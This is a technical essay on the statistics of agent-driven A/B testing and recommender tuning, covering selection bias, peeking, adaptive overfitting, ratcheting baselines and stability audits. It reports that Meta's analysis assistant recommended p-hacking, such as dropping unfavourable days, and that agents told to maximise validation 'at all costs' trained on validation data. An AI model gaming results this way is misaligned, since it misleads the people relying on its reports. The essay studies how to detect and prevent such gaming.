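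The theory behind shrinkage suits a set of different product changes that a company releases by fixed criteria. Mudd and colleagues point out that it does not suit repeated tests of one change to a recommender if the estimate uses only the tests that passed. The method then needs an explicit adjustment for selection. An agent could easily create this problem by retrying an idea with trivial edits and recording each attempt as a new experiment. Engineers' past experiments may also be a poor guide to how often an agent's ideas work.

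Companies also overstate their total progress when they add up the measured gains from every successful launch. Lee and Shen (2018) developed a correction for this total at Airbnb. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on testing several treatments at once, explains that their method adjusts for the bias from adding up only the significant results. Airbnb can use it to get a rough estimate of what a year of launches achieved, but not to identify which launches were ineffective.

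### Stopping when the result looks good

An ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the experimenter chose the length of the test in advance. If someone checks a change that has no effect ten times at regular intervals and stops at the first significant result, the chance of finding one rises from 5% to about 19%. In roughly half of those cases, the change will look like an improvement.

YouTube's slow-loop agent ends weak experiments early. Unlike declaring a winner early, this does not by itself create false passes, but it does discard some good changes that start badly.

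Always-valid inference, which Johari, Koomen and colleagues (2022) developed for A/B tests, allows continuous checking. It widens the confidence interval enough that the chance of it ever excluding the true value is at most 5%, however often anyone looks. In a common version, the interval extends at least 3.0 standard errors to each side, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary one. Matching the precision of an ordinary interval at a fixed sample size therefore takes about 2.4 times as many users, but a test of a very good or very bad change can end early. The correction covers repeated looks at one change, so an agent with 200 changes still needs a separate correction for the number of changes.

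Software may not follow the theory exactly. In the test of rounded buttons at the theme park SeaWorld, Kohavi and colleagues obtained a p-value of 0.20 from the ordinary method, while the commercial platform Optimizely reported an always-valid value of 0.08. An always-valid value can end up lower because it keeps the lowest value reached earlier in the test. But Optimizely's confidence figure sometimes fell, although according to its documentation it only rises. Customer support attributed the falls to how the software handles seasonal changes.

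### Agents that search for significance

Meta has seen an AI agent make these problems worse. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that helps Meta's experimenters analyse A/B tests. A language model chooses which procedures to run, and fixed code calculates every number. In some sessions, the assistant nevertheless recommended p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. For example, it suggested removing readings from unfavourable days.

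Some experimenters asked for this directly. One asked whether any seven-day period gave a significant result. Another asked for valid reasons to drop a date that was keeping the result from being significant. Fixed code does not prevent this, because every number can be correct while the choice of which one to report is misleading. A four-week test with ten independent metrics has 40 combinations of week and metric. If the change does nothing, the chance that at least one combination shows a significant gain is 64%.

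An analyst might once have needed hours to search across metrics or time windows for a significant result, which discouraged people from trying, but with the assistant each extra comparison takes seconds. Meta has started to audit completed sessions for these searches, for exclusions made after seeing the data, and for extensions to running tests. Daley and colleagues let the assistant look anywhere when debugging, but want launch decisions to rest on metrics, success criteria and a duration fixed beforehand. They do not report how common p-hacking was or how much of it the audit catches.

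*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) cites findings that automated research systems frequently p-hack without human direction. The usual safeguard in science is preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they collect the data. This works poorly for studies of an existing language model, because anyone can query the model repeatedly before committing. It is easier for a company running A/B tests, because nobody can see data from future users in advance.

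### Testing the winner again

In a confirmation experiment, the company fixes one candidate, one main metric and one test length, then runs a new test on users whose data was not used to choose the candidate. A useless candidate then has a 2.5% chance of passing, regardless of the size of the earlier search. In the example of 1,000 ideas, a second test of the same size would pass 64 of the 80 good ideas and fewer than one of the false ones. The share of passes that are false would drop from 22% to under 1%.

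The second test takes time and traffic, and it rejects some real improvements. It can reject many of them if the company chooses its sample size using the first estimate. Suppose a winner appears to be 2.8 standard errors above zero but is really 2.0 above. A repeat of the same size has about a 52% chance of passing, rather than the 80% implied by the first estimate. A shrunken estimate gives a better idea of how many users the second test needs.

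Companies can save traffic by repeating only doubtful results. Airbnb's search team accepts results with p-values below 0.01 and repeats tests with p-values between 0.01 and 0.10, according to Kohavi's comment on *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*. Kohavi and Chen similarly propose extending selected experiments, which they find reduces false positives for a small increase in running time. A p-value below 0.01 is weaker evidence when it belongs to the best of 200 candidates, so an agent would need a stricter cut-off for skipping the repeat.

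Mudd and colleagues call large-scale replication prohibitively expensive, which may be true for a platform with thousands of experiments. But GEARS recommends only a few policies per session, so confirming them would take far less traffic than repeating everything. For larger effects, Meta could split the original billion users, searching for policies in one half and testing the winner in the other. At the published session's precision, a true lift of 0.10% would be about 3.6 standard errors from zero in half the data, but a lift of 0.04%, close to what Meta reports on several surfaces, would be only about 1.4. Confirming the smaller lift with 80% power would take about two billion fresh users.

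## Repeated testing: reused data and a moving baseline

Most tests in an agent's loop offer less protection than a confirmation test on fresh users, because they reuse the same recorded data. The agent scores a change on that data and uses the result to decide what to try next. Over time, its candidates start to fit the noise in the data as well as users' preferences, which researchers call adaptive overfitting. This can do more damage than picking the luckiest candidate from a fixed list, because the agent uses earlier scores to create new candidates.

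In a long run, every accepted change also becomes the baseline for the next comparison, so one lucky score can affect hundreds of later decisions, even if each comparison uses fresh data.

### How scores leak into candidates

If a coin toss decided whether each user clicked in a test set of 1,000 cases, no model could be expected to predict more than half of them correctly. But if an agent submits 200 sets of random guesses, the best of them scores about 54% by luck.

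The agent can do much better than that if it uses the scores. It keeps the sets that scored above 50%, reverses every guess in those that scored below 50%, and takes a majority vote of all 200 on each case. The adjusted sets are right about 51.3% of the time on average, but the vote is right about 64% of the time. The vote would be right half the time on new cases.

An agent that tries small tweaks, keeps those that raise the score and combines them is doing a milder version of submitting random guesses and keeping the ones that score well. Blum and Hardt (2015) note in *The Ladder* that the error of an ordinary competition leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 200 submissions to 800 could therefore double the error. If the agent only picked the best of a fixed list, the same increase would raise the overstatement from about 2.75 to 3.2 standard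 errors.

### A fresh test for every candidate

The cleanest remedy is to test each candidate on data that no earlier candidate has touched. Evidence-Governed Evolution, Lonkar's scheme for self-modifying agents, does this by dividing the data into three parts. The agent may use the development data however it likes and may compare designs on the validation data. The audit data stays closed until the candidate, the metrics and the margins are fixed. If the agent edits the candidate because of an audit result, the edited version needs a new audit sample.

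Hoeffding's inequality gives the price of this. It uses only the range of the data, so it holds whatever the distribution looks like. For each test case, the company scores the candidate and the baseline and subtracts one from the other. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the differences lie between −1 and 1, and the number of independent cases needed is

*n* = 2 × ln(1/*e*) / *h*²

where *h* is the margin of error and *e* is the permitted chance that the true difference falls below the estimate by more than *h*. Splitting an error budget of 0.05 over 200 candidates leaves *e* = 0.00025 for each. A margin of 0.02 then takes about 41,500 cases per candidate, and a margin of 0.001 takes about 16.6 million. Testing all 200 at the finer margin would use 3.3 billion cases.

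These numbers are higher than necessary for small changes. If the candidate and the baseline get the same score on 99% of cases and differ by a full point on the rest, about 121,000 cases are enough for a margin of 0.001 under the usual normal approximation. But the cases have to be independent. A hundred videos shown to one person are closer to one case than to a hundred, and Lonkar warns that treating them as separate understates the uncertainty.

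Lonkar's version needs more cases because it has to cover a sequence of candidates with no fixed end. Each candidate's share of the error budget shrinks with the square of its position in the sequence. With a single metric and a margin of 0.02, the first candidate needs about 21,000 cases and the 200th about 74,000. The candidate count never resets, even after a rejection or a rollback. The scheme also compares the automatic evaluator with a more trusted one for every candidate, and estimating that difference to the same margin takes four times as many cases.

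In Lonkar's simulation, the scheme accepted no harmful candidates. With 5,000 cases for each of the two samples, it accepted between 53% and 76% of the good candidates, even though each improved the score by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20,000 cases per sample, it accepted all of them. Recommender teams, however, often look for gains hundreds of times smaller than 0.25.

A large platform may still have enough fresh data for offline tests, since it records millions of new interactions a day. New live experiments require far more resources.

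### Giving the agent less to learn from

A company that can't afford fresh data can limit how much each test reveals. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, put an algorithm called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout set, the data kept back for testing. The analyst can study the training data freely but can only ask Thresholdout about the holdout set. For each idea, it does the following:

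1. It computes the idea's average score on the training data and on the holdout set.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01, it replies with the training score. The analyst could already compute that number, so the only news is that the two scores are close.
3. If they differ by more, it replies with the holdout score plus a small random error and deducts one from a fixed budget.
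4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Random noise in the threshold prevents the analyst from finding the exact holdout score by trying slightly different ideas until the answer changes.

For example, a model might predict clicks with 72.0% accuracy on the training data and 71.6% on the holdout set. Thresholdout returns 72.0%. A second model gets 78% on the training data but only 71% on the holdout set, so Thresholdout returns about 71% and the budget falls by one. The holdout set therefore lasts much longer if the agent's ideas generalise than if they don't. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true value until the budget runs out, provided the holdout set is large enough and its cases are drawn independently from the population of interest.

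The tolerance is a problem for a mature recommender. In the example, Thresholdout returned a value 0.4 points too high, an error larger than many real improvements. It can catch a badly overfitted model, but a gate meant to detect a gain of 0.1 points would need a much finer threshold and far more data.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder was made for competition leaderboards, where people submit predictions to be scored. It stores the best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by a set step, the Ladder shows the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it shows the old best score again, so the participant can't tell whether the submission fell just short or did much worse.

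This works because it keeps the history of feedback short. If the error rate can fall from 100% to 0% only in steps of one point, it can improve only about a hundred times, however many submissions there are. A list of which submissions improved the score, and what the new scores were, records everything the participant has learned about the test data. A list that short can't capture many of the chance patterns in a large test set. The worst-case error shrinks with the cube root of the amount of test data, so halving it takes eight times as much data rather than the usual four.

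Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against a deliberate attack and on real submissions to a machine-learning competition on the website Kaggle. The attack quickly made Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard very inaccurate but biased the Ladder only slightly. On the real submissions, the two leaderboards were nearly the same. There was little overfitting in that competition, so the second test shows that the Ladder does little harm but doesn't show that it was needed.

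Someone who opens several accounts gets a separate history of feedback from each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data needed to keep the Ladder accurate grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten agent sessions that query one test set and share their notes are much like one person with ten accounts. A company should therefore keep one Ladder for all the sessions rather than start a new one for each.

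Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, go further and tell the agent only whether each model improved on the best so far. They also fix the number of questions and the number of improvements in advance. The margin of error for the *j*th improvement is then

√( ln(2*N*ⱼ / δⱼ) / (2*n*) )

where *n* is the number of test cases, *N*ⱼ is the number of different yes-or-no histories that could lead to that improvement, and δⱼ is its share of the error budget. With 50 questions, about 14 million histories could lead to a seventh improvement. Because the formula uses the logarithm of that number, the margin with 5,000 test cases only grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh.

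The next table compares how much test data each method needs, calculated with the formulas from the proofs. It assumes 200 candidates, scores between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 0.02 and a 5% chance of any error.

| Method | Total test cases | Which scores the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data for each candidate | 2.2 million | Every candidate |
| Thresholdout, with a budget of 10 | 370 million | Every answer until the budget runs out |
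| Ladder, with steps of 0.01 | 5.8 million | The best score so far |
| One-bit feedback, at most 10 improvements | 51,000 | Each new best candidate |

For 200 candidates, Thresholdout's formal guarantee requires far more data than using fresh test data would. Its proof covers the worst possible analyst and uses loose constants, so the method probably works with much less data in practice, but the company would then lose the guarantee. One-bit feedback needs relatively little data because it allows only ten improvements, after which the company needs a new test set. At a tolerance of 0.001, one-bit feedback would need about 20 million cases.

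### How much agents overfit in practice

Ordinary research seems to overfit test sets much less than a determined analyst could in theory. Bertran and colleagues cite a study that compared public rankings with final rankings on separate data in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little overfitting.

In their own experiments, agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus worked on eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and predicting income from census data. For up to several hundred rounds, each agent edited training code, trained a model and asked for its score on a validation set. The researchers also scored the models on a holdout set that the agents never saw. The two scores moved closely together on all eight tasks. In separate runs, agents that got only one-bit feedback did at least as well on the holdout set as agents that saw full scores, and on the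 five classification tasks their validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 points.

Bertran and colleagues think that agents overfit so little because good strategies can be described briefly. A short description can name an architecture and a learning rate, but it has little room for the quirks of thousands of test cases. To test this, they had another agent compress each winning strategy into at most 32 tokens (about two dozen words). A fresh agent then built a model from that description and the training data, without access to the validation set. In 38 of 41 cases, the new model came within 5% of the original's performance or beat it.

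The agents did overfit when the researchers made it easy. The researchers gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". For some tasks, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. Many agents trained on the validation data, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Rebuilding from a short description flagged all 38 and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. A company could use this as an audit, though a method that looks for gaps of 5% would miss the small overstatements that matter in a mature recommender. In the normal runs, the researchers used a simpler safeguard and kept the validation examples out of the agents' workspace.

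Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of choosing training settings on the test data, which textbooks forbid. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, then compared the one that scored best on the test set with the one that scored best on a separate validation set.

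Choosing settings on the test set raised the test score by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, an image benchmark. On MRPC, a small benchmark of whether two sentences mean the same thing, it added 1.0 to 1.6 points. The inflation was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of model type and benchmark, but it was usually smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, both methods led to the same settings in almost half the runs. The rankings of model types hardly changed, and the top model on each benchmark stayed the same.

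These results are good evidence that moderate reuse doesn't ruin comparisons between quite different models, but they are less reassuring about agents that tune live systems. Random search doesn't use earlier results, as an agent can, and 30 trials is a short search. Fregonara and colleagues point out that the comparison stays fair only when all models get the same treatment. An agent's latest candidate has benefited from many evaluations on the test data, and an older, hand-made baseline may not have. An advantage of 0.1 points can decide whether a small change passes a gate, even though it won't change which of eight architectures comes first.

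Agents also lose some performance by choosing the wrong candidate. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) gave agents 24 hours for each of 29 past Kaggle competitions. They compared the submission with the best agent-reported validation score to the one that scored best on the hidden test. The share of human entries beaten was 1.9 percentage points lower for the first submission when agents worked in one continuous session, and 6.8 points lower (95% interval 4.3 to 9.6) when the candidates came from independent runs.

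Overfitting explains only part of this gap. The submission that looks best in hindsight owes part of its hidden-test score to luck, so even a perfect judge of quality would fall short of that score. Brilliantov and colleagues also suspect that the independent runs are hard to compare because each made its own validation set. When they gave the runs a shared starting point in a 12-hour experiment, the gap fell from 5.4 to 2.0 points. But the agents' chosen submissions did not improve, and the gap shrank because the best available submissions got worse. A small gap is therefore not worth much as a goal in itself.

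The text of a configuration can show overfitting more clearly than its scores do. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) used three automatic methods to improve an agent that performs computer tasks. One method, GEPA, rewrites the agent's prompt and raised the pass rate on the first set of tasks from 62.5% to 70.8%. When the researchers added new tasks, the optimised agent passed 54.5% of the combined set, while the original agent passed 56.8%.

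The percentages are consistent with only 44 trials on the combined set, which would mean the improved agent did worse by a single trial. The prompt is better evidence, because it had grown from 5 lines to 103 and included named lessons for individual tasks and details that appeared to come straight from the first set. The method that did best throughout rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve. That method is a product of the researchers' own company, and its results also come from small samples.

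A simple precaution is to keep a third set of tasks that the search never uses. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from MIT and Amazon that improves coding agents. The system learns from 110 training tasks, receives a short summary of its results on 50 validation tasks after every round, and uses those same 50 to choose the final version. Because the validation results guide both the edits and the final choice, they can overstate how good the chosen version is. The paper therefore reports that version's accuracy on 108 newer tasks that the system never used.

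### When a lucky score becomes the baseline

In NetEase's AutoLR, an error in one test can affect later ones. After each offline evaluation, AutoLR can discard a change, store it for later, or keep it. A kept change becomes part of the code that all later candidates start from and are compared against. Zhang and colleagues call the risk the "KEEP ratchet", because lucky results raise the recorded score and nothing lowers it again.

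When they audited AutoLR's 1,586 evaluations, records of the thresholds in force were incomplete, so they used 0.001 as a common reference.

| | Single- and two-column feed | Immersive-video feed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations with a numerical result | 810 | 773 |
| Interquartile range of score changes | 0.00126 | 0.00120 |
| Share above the 0.001 reference | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Share kept as the new baseline | 3.8% | 5.0% |

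The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the results, was slightly larger than the threshold. It measures how much the candidates differed from one another, not how much one candidate's score would vary if AutoLR ran it again, and some of the spread comes from real differences between candidates. If the results had followed a bell curve centred on zero, 13% to 14% would have exceeded 0.001. Fewer did, which suggests that the typical change made the score slightly worse.

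AutoLR's software can raise the threshold when scores are noisy, by estimating the noise from repeated runs and requiring a gain of at least a set multiple of it. In the audited configuration, this feature was off and no usable noise estimates had survived. A single run above the fixed threshold could change the baseline if the protected metrics held up. The percentages imply about 70 such changes. Without repeated runs of the same code, Zhang and colleagues could not estimate how many were false.

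This noise can be substantial. In the *VERSE* experiments, the same unmodified coding agent averaged 34.0% over three test evaluations and 31.8% over another three.

Suppose 100 proposed changes have no real effect. For each one, the system runs both the candidate and the current baseline, and the noise in the difference has a standard deviation equal to the threshold. About 16 candidates will pass by chance, with an average apparent gain of about 1.5 thresholds, so the log will record a total improvement of about 24 thresholds. With a threshold of 0.001, the score appears to have risen by 0.024, but the final version is no better than the first.

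The next table shows how the result depends on the candidates and on how the system treats the baseline.

| 100 candidates | Accepted | Recorded gain, in thresholds | True change, in thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless, baseline run again each time | 16 | 24 | 0 |
| Worthless, baseline's old score stored | 1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Each slightly harmful (half a threshold), baseline run again | 7 | 10 | −3.3 |
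| Worthless, baseline run again, passes repeated once | 2 or 3 | 4 | 0 |

Storing the old score slows the build-up of false gains, because after a lucky candidate passes, the next must beat its inflated score by the full threshold. The total recorded gain therefore can't far exceed the gain from the luckiest single run. A fresh baseline removes the earlier luck from the comparison but not from the recorded total, so new luck can add to it. However, an inflated stored score can also block real progress. A change whose true improvement equals the threshold would pass about half the time against a fresh baseline, but only a few percent of the time against the inflated score. A stored score also goes out of date when the test data changes.

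The slightly harmful candidates are the most worrying case because the log shows steady improvement while the system gets worse. The typical AutoLR candidate may also have been slightly harmful, although nobody knows whether the noise was as large as in this example.

A false acceptance can also affect which research directions the agent tries next. AutoLR scores each direction partly by its past success rate, calculated as (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2). A direction with three failed attempts gets 0.2. If one of those attempts is accepted by chance and counted as a success, the direction gets 0.4, and the agent is more likely to return to it even though it has never worked.

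In the example, repeating the comparison for candidates that pass removes most of the false acceptances and adds only about 16 comparisons to the original 100. Zhang and colleagues recommend such a repeat before any change to the baseline, and recommend leaving the baseline unchanged when there is no valid noise estimate. A promising change can be stored in the meantime. They have not tested these safeguards. Engineers still choose which changes go to live tests, so the immediate effect of a false acceptance is wasted search rather than a bad release.

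The company should also keep the original version and occasionally run it next to the current one on the same data. In the first row of the table, the log records 24 thresholds of apparent progress, but a single direct comparison would show a difference of zero, give or take about one threshold.

### Small losses that add up

The moving baseline also weakens guardrails. Suppose a company allows each change to reduce podcast listening by up to 0.05%. Twenty such reductions, each at the limit, lower listening by about 1%. All twenty changes can pass an accurate test, because each test compares the new version only with the one just before it.

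*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Fastino Labs that retrains small language models after they make mistakes in production. Each update may get at most two previously correct test cases wrong. This is strict for one update, but if "previously correct" always refers to the model being replaced, twenty updates could lose up to forty cases that the first model got right.

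Lonkar avoids this by using two comparisons. A candidate has to beat the current version on the metric it is meant to improve, but its losses on protected metrics are measured against a fixed reference version. If the allowed loss is 0.05%, the total loss across all updates can't exceed 0.05%, as long as the tests' confidence bounds hold.

Eventually the reference becomes too old, and the company has to replace it. Lonkar requires a "bridge test" between the old reference and the new one, with fresh data and its own loss allowance. The largest possible loss from the original version is then the current allowance plus the allowances of all the bridge tests. With four replacements and each allowance set at 0.05%, the total is 0.25%, even if the company has released a hundred changes. This sum is valid only if the metric and the population stay the same, so it no longer holds if the company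 redefines "podcast listening" or expands into a new country.

A long-term holdback group applies the same idea to live users. The company keeps a small, randomly selected share of users on an old configuration for months while everyone else gets each new release. Comparing the two groups shows the combined effect of all the changes, which is much easier to detect than the effect of each one. For the video service where 40% of users are still active after a month, an 80% chance of detecting a 1% relative fall would require a holdback group of about 118,000 users, if the rest of the audience is much larger. Detecting a single relative fall of 0.05% would require about 47 million.

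Operators can also use a holdback group to check claimed gains. In the nine launch reviews for NetEase's two feeds, the reported increases in total viewing time add up to 10.83%. Zhang and colleagues warn that this sum is only descriptive because it combines separate tests on different feeds. Comparison with a group that had received none of the releases on one feed would show how much those releases together had raised viewing time there.

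Users who are held back miss real improvements, and engineers have to keep an old version working for them. The groups also influence each other. If the old version learns from everyone's clicks, it changes as the new version changes what people watch. Creators who adapt their videos to the new ranking also affect both groups. The comparison can show a loss but not which of the twenty changes caused it, so the company has to reverse some of them to find out.

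The agent should not receive the holdback results after every release. If it uses them to choose its next change, the holdback becomes another reused test set.

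## Stability audits: will the configuration still work later?

A long-term holdback group shows whether past releases have kept working, but only after users have had them for months. A stability audit is meant to predict this before release, by checking whether the features or effects that a configuration relies on stay the same over time or under small changes. GEARS audits the features that define its user groups.

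### The cohort shift ratio

GEARS ranks users by a feature, such as how many videos they watched in the past two days, and cuts the ranking into either four equal groups (a quantile split) or two groups divided at the 25th or 75th percentile (a binary split). The cohort shift ratio is the share of users who change groups over six months.

Eight users are enough to show the calculation.

| User | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
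|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos in January | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 30 |
| Videos in July | 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 16 | 11 | 28 |

In January the four equal groups are AB, CD, EF and GH. In July they are AB, CE, DG and FH. D, E, F and G have changed groups, so the ratio is 4/8, or 50%. With a binary split at the 75th percentile, the top group changes from GH to FH, and the ratio is 25%. With the split at the 25th percentile, the bottom group is AB both times and the ratio is zero.

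This example recalculates the percentiles in July, so if everyone had watched half as much in July as in January, nobody would have changed groups. A fixed cut-off of 10 videos would have made F and G change groups.

Yun and colleagues set their limits on the share of users who change groups by comparing features with a baseline set they already considered stable. Over six months, 6% of users changed groups under a quantile split of the baseline set, and 2% under a binary split. The corresponding figures were 16% and 4% for Feature 2, 30% and 10% to 12% for Feature 3, and about 50% and 20% for Feature 4. Feature 5 has only a binary figure, about 30%. GEARS excludes features above 45% for a quantile split or 15% for a binary one, so Features 4 and 5 fail. Feature 3 is well under the quantile limit, but Yun and colleagues list it as stable only for binary splits, which suggests they also apply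 a stricter limit or their own judgement.

If a feature were pure noise, users would land in random places in the ranking each time, and 75% would change groups under a quantile split and 37.5% under a binary one. A feature at the limit moves 60% as many users as pure noise would under a quantile split, and 40% as many under a binary split.

A binary ratio of 15% can also mean high turnover in the smaller group. When percentiles are recalculated, as many users leave that group as join it, so 7.5% of all users have left it. If the group contains 25% of all users, 30% of its members have left. The same calculation gives 16% for the policy in the published GEARS session, which had a ratio of 8%, assuming a binary split.

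The effect of this turnover depends on how the policy assigns treatments. Suppose a treatment raises viewing by 0.8% among people who are currently very active and lowers it by 0.4% among everyone else. If the company fixes the list of very active users at launch and 30% of them later become less active, the average gain among treated users falls by almost half, from 0.8% to 0.44%, even though the feature passes the audit. If the company updates the list every day, the gain stays at 0.8%. Yun and colleagues don't specify which method Meta uses.

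### What the ratio leaves out

The cohort shift ratio measures whether users stay in their groups. It doesn't measure whether the treatment keeps working on them.

Suppose a video service shows more sensational clips to the most active quarter of its users. In the first month these users watch 0.8% more than they otherwise would. By the sixth month they are tired of the clips and watch 0.4% less. If everyone watches about the same amount, the effect on total viewing goes from +0.2% to −0.1%. Nobody changes groups during the six months, so the cohort shift ratio is zero and the policy passes with the best possible score.

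The audit can also reject a policy that works. Suppose the service gives users a simpler feed for their first 30 days, and 20% of current users are in that period. Six months later, all of them have moved to the other group. The ratio is therefore at least 20%, above the limit for a binary split, but the simpler feed may help the next newcomers as much as it helped these.

Comparing January with July mixes permanent changes with seasonal ones that will reverse by the next January. Comparing two Januaries would remove most of the seasonal movement. If the ratio compares only two dates, it also doesn't count anyone who changed groups and came back in between.

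### How effects change over time

Treatment effects don't usually reverse over time. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom did not see reversals as a common problem. In a review of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. However, there is little systematic public evidence, and companies tend to stop clearly bad changes early, so the experiments that run for months are not a representative sample.

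The size of an effect changes more often. It can shrink as the novelty of a change wears off. At Pinterest, notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. Effects can also grow. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its long-term size, according to the workshop. If it approaches that size exponentially, a one-week test captures about 15% of the final effect, a two-week test 28% and a three-month test 88%. When the music service Pandora experimented with the number of adverts, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

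Reversals seem to be concentrated in a few areas, including changes to content quality, which a feed-tuning agent might make. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking formula, including those that penalised clickbait. After one month the group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years it was less active than other users. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a holdout group. A gate that relied on the early results would have passed Facebook's change and blocked YouTube's.

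Seasons affect the treated and control groups alike, so they usually change the difference between the groups less than the totals. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, found that treatment effects in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash varied much less from day to day than the control group's averages. They use this stability to predict a new change's effect on day 55 from its first 20 days, by finding past experiments whose early effects followed a similar path. The method needs a large stock of long experiments, and a new kind of change may have no good match. Some effects are themselves seasonal, so a rule that promotes gift ideas might do well in a December test but have no effect in March.

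Users who leave can make an effect look more stable than it is. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) warns against relying on long-term averages over active users alone. Suppose 90 people watch 60 minutes a day, 10 people watch 10 minutes, and a change drives the second group away. Average daily viewing per active user rises from 55 to 60 minutes, although total daily viewing falls from 5,500 to 5,400 minutes. A cohort shift ratio that counts only people present at both dates would miss the same 10 users.

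### Policies that change their own features

Some policies change the behaviour they use to sort people. Meta (2022) describes this risk for Instagram's notifications. Many very active users would see the stories listed in a daily digest anyway, so Instagram could send them fewer notifications. But some of these users may be active because of the notifications and become less active without them.

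A rule might stop the digest for anyone who opened the app on at least five of the past seven days. Without the digest, a user who relied on it opens the app on only three days, so the rule restores it. The user then becomes active again, and the rule stops the digest once more. A cohort shift ratio calculated from pre-launch data could not reflect this cycle, because the rule that causes it did not exist yet.

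The company can look for the problem during the A/B test by calculating the ratio separately for treated and control users. If 8% of control users and 14% of treated users change groups, both figures are under GEARS's 15% limit. The six-point difference is still a warning, since random assignment means the policy probably caused it. The difference may be intended, though, because a policy meant to make inactive people more active should move some of them out of the inactive group.

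### The evidence for GEARS's thresholds

Yun and colleagues offer little evidence that a low cohort shift ratio predicts a lasting gain. They set both limits at 7.5 times the ratio of a single baseline feature set and don't explain why 7.5 is the right multiple. Any binary limit between 12% and 20% would have sorted their features the same way.

They tested the audit on four candidate policies from one randomised experiment. After filtering out the high-variance candidates, they found that the remaining policy's gains stayed consistent over one month. That is a good sign for this policy, but the audit is meant to detect drift over six months, and an effect on daily users might reach only half its final size in the first month. They also don't report how the rejected policies performed. If those policies' gains lasted just as well, the audit removed useful policies for no benefit.

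A more convincing study would take perhaps 20 policies that passed and 20 that failed, release each to a small random group, and compare how much of the original gain remained after six months. Until someone does this, the ratio is best used as an easy way to spot features that change very quickly. Feature 4 may well be a poor basis for a fixed list of users, whatever the exact limit should be.

### Repeat runs on other machines

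An engineer can test stability more directly by rerunning the same configuration under different conditions. For a database, this means using other machines, and for a recommender it could mean retraining the model with different random seeds.

*TUNA* (Freischuetz, Kroth and Kanellis, 2025) shows that a configuration tuned on one machine can perform much worse on others with identical specifications. The researchers ran 30 automated searches for good settings for the database PostgreSQL, each on its own virtual machine in Microsoft's cloud. They then installed the best configuration from each search on 10 new machines of the same kind. Performance varied widely for 13 of the 30, and some configurations lost more than 70% of their speed. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, stating that 63.3% of the winning configurations, which would be 19 of 30, could lose at least 30%.

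The new machines were working normally. The problem came from how PostgreSQL chooses between methods of running a query. For one query, it predicted that the best two methods would take almost the same time, but one took about a hundred times as long as the other. Under the winning settings, tiny differences between machines were enough to change which method it chose, so a test on one machine could easily miss the problem.

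TUNA, the tuning system that Freischuetz and colleagues built in response, tries each configuration on one machine, then repeats the promising ones on more machines, up to 10. It measures stability with the relative range:

relative range = (best result − worst result) / average result

Suppose a configuration handles 500, 450 and 530 transactions a second on three machines. The relative range, which is the range divided by the mean, is 80/493, or 16%. This is below TUNA's limit of 30%. If a configuration exceeds the limit, TUNA halves its score so that the search avoids similar settings. Otherwise it adjusts the results for machine noise and uses the lowest one. Freischuetz and colleagues chose the limit after running 1,000 configurations on 10 machines each. The relative ranges formed two clusters, and 30% fell in the gap between them. That gap is a better basis for a threshold than a multiple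 of one baseline.

On a standard benchmark of business transactions, TUNA's configurations averaged 1,925 transactions a second on new machines, compared with 1,989 for those from ordinary tuning. But the standard deviation was 69 for TUNA and 206 for ordinary tuning. Two of the configurations from ordinary tuning were slower on average than PostgreSQL's default settings, although they had looked about twice as fast during tuning. For the data store Redis, three configurations from ordinary tuning crashed about 30% of the time on new machines. None of TUNA's crashed, though their response times were 4.3% longer on average.

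Freischuetz and colleagues chose 10 machines because that gave a 95% chance of catching every unstable configuration of the kind they had seen. Rarer failures are harder to catch. If a configuration fails on one machine in 10, a test on three machines has a 27% chance of including a bad one, and a test on 10 has a 65% chance. If a configuration passes on all 10 machines, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is no higher than 26%.

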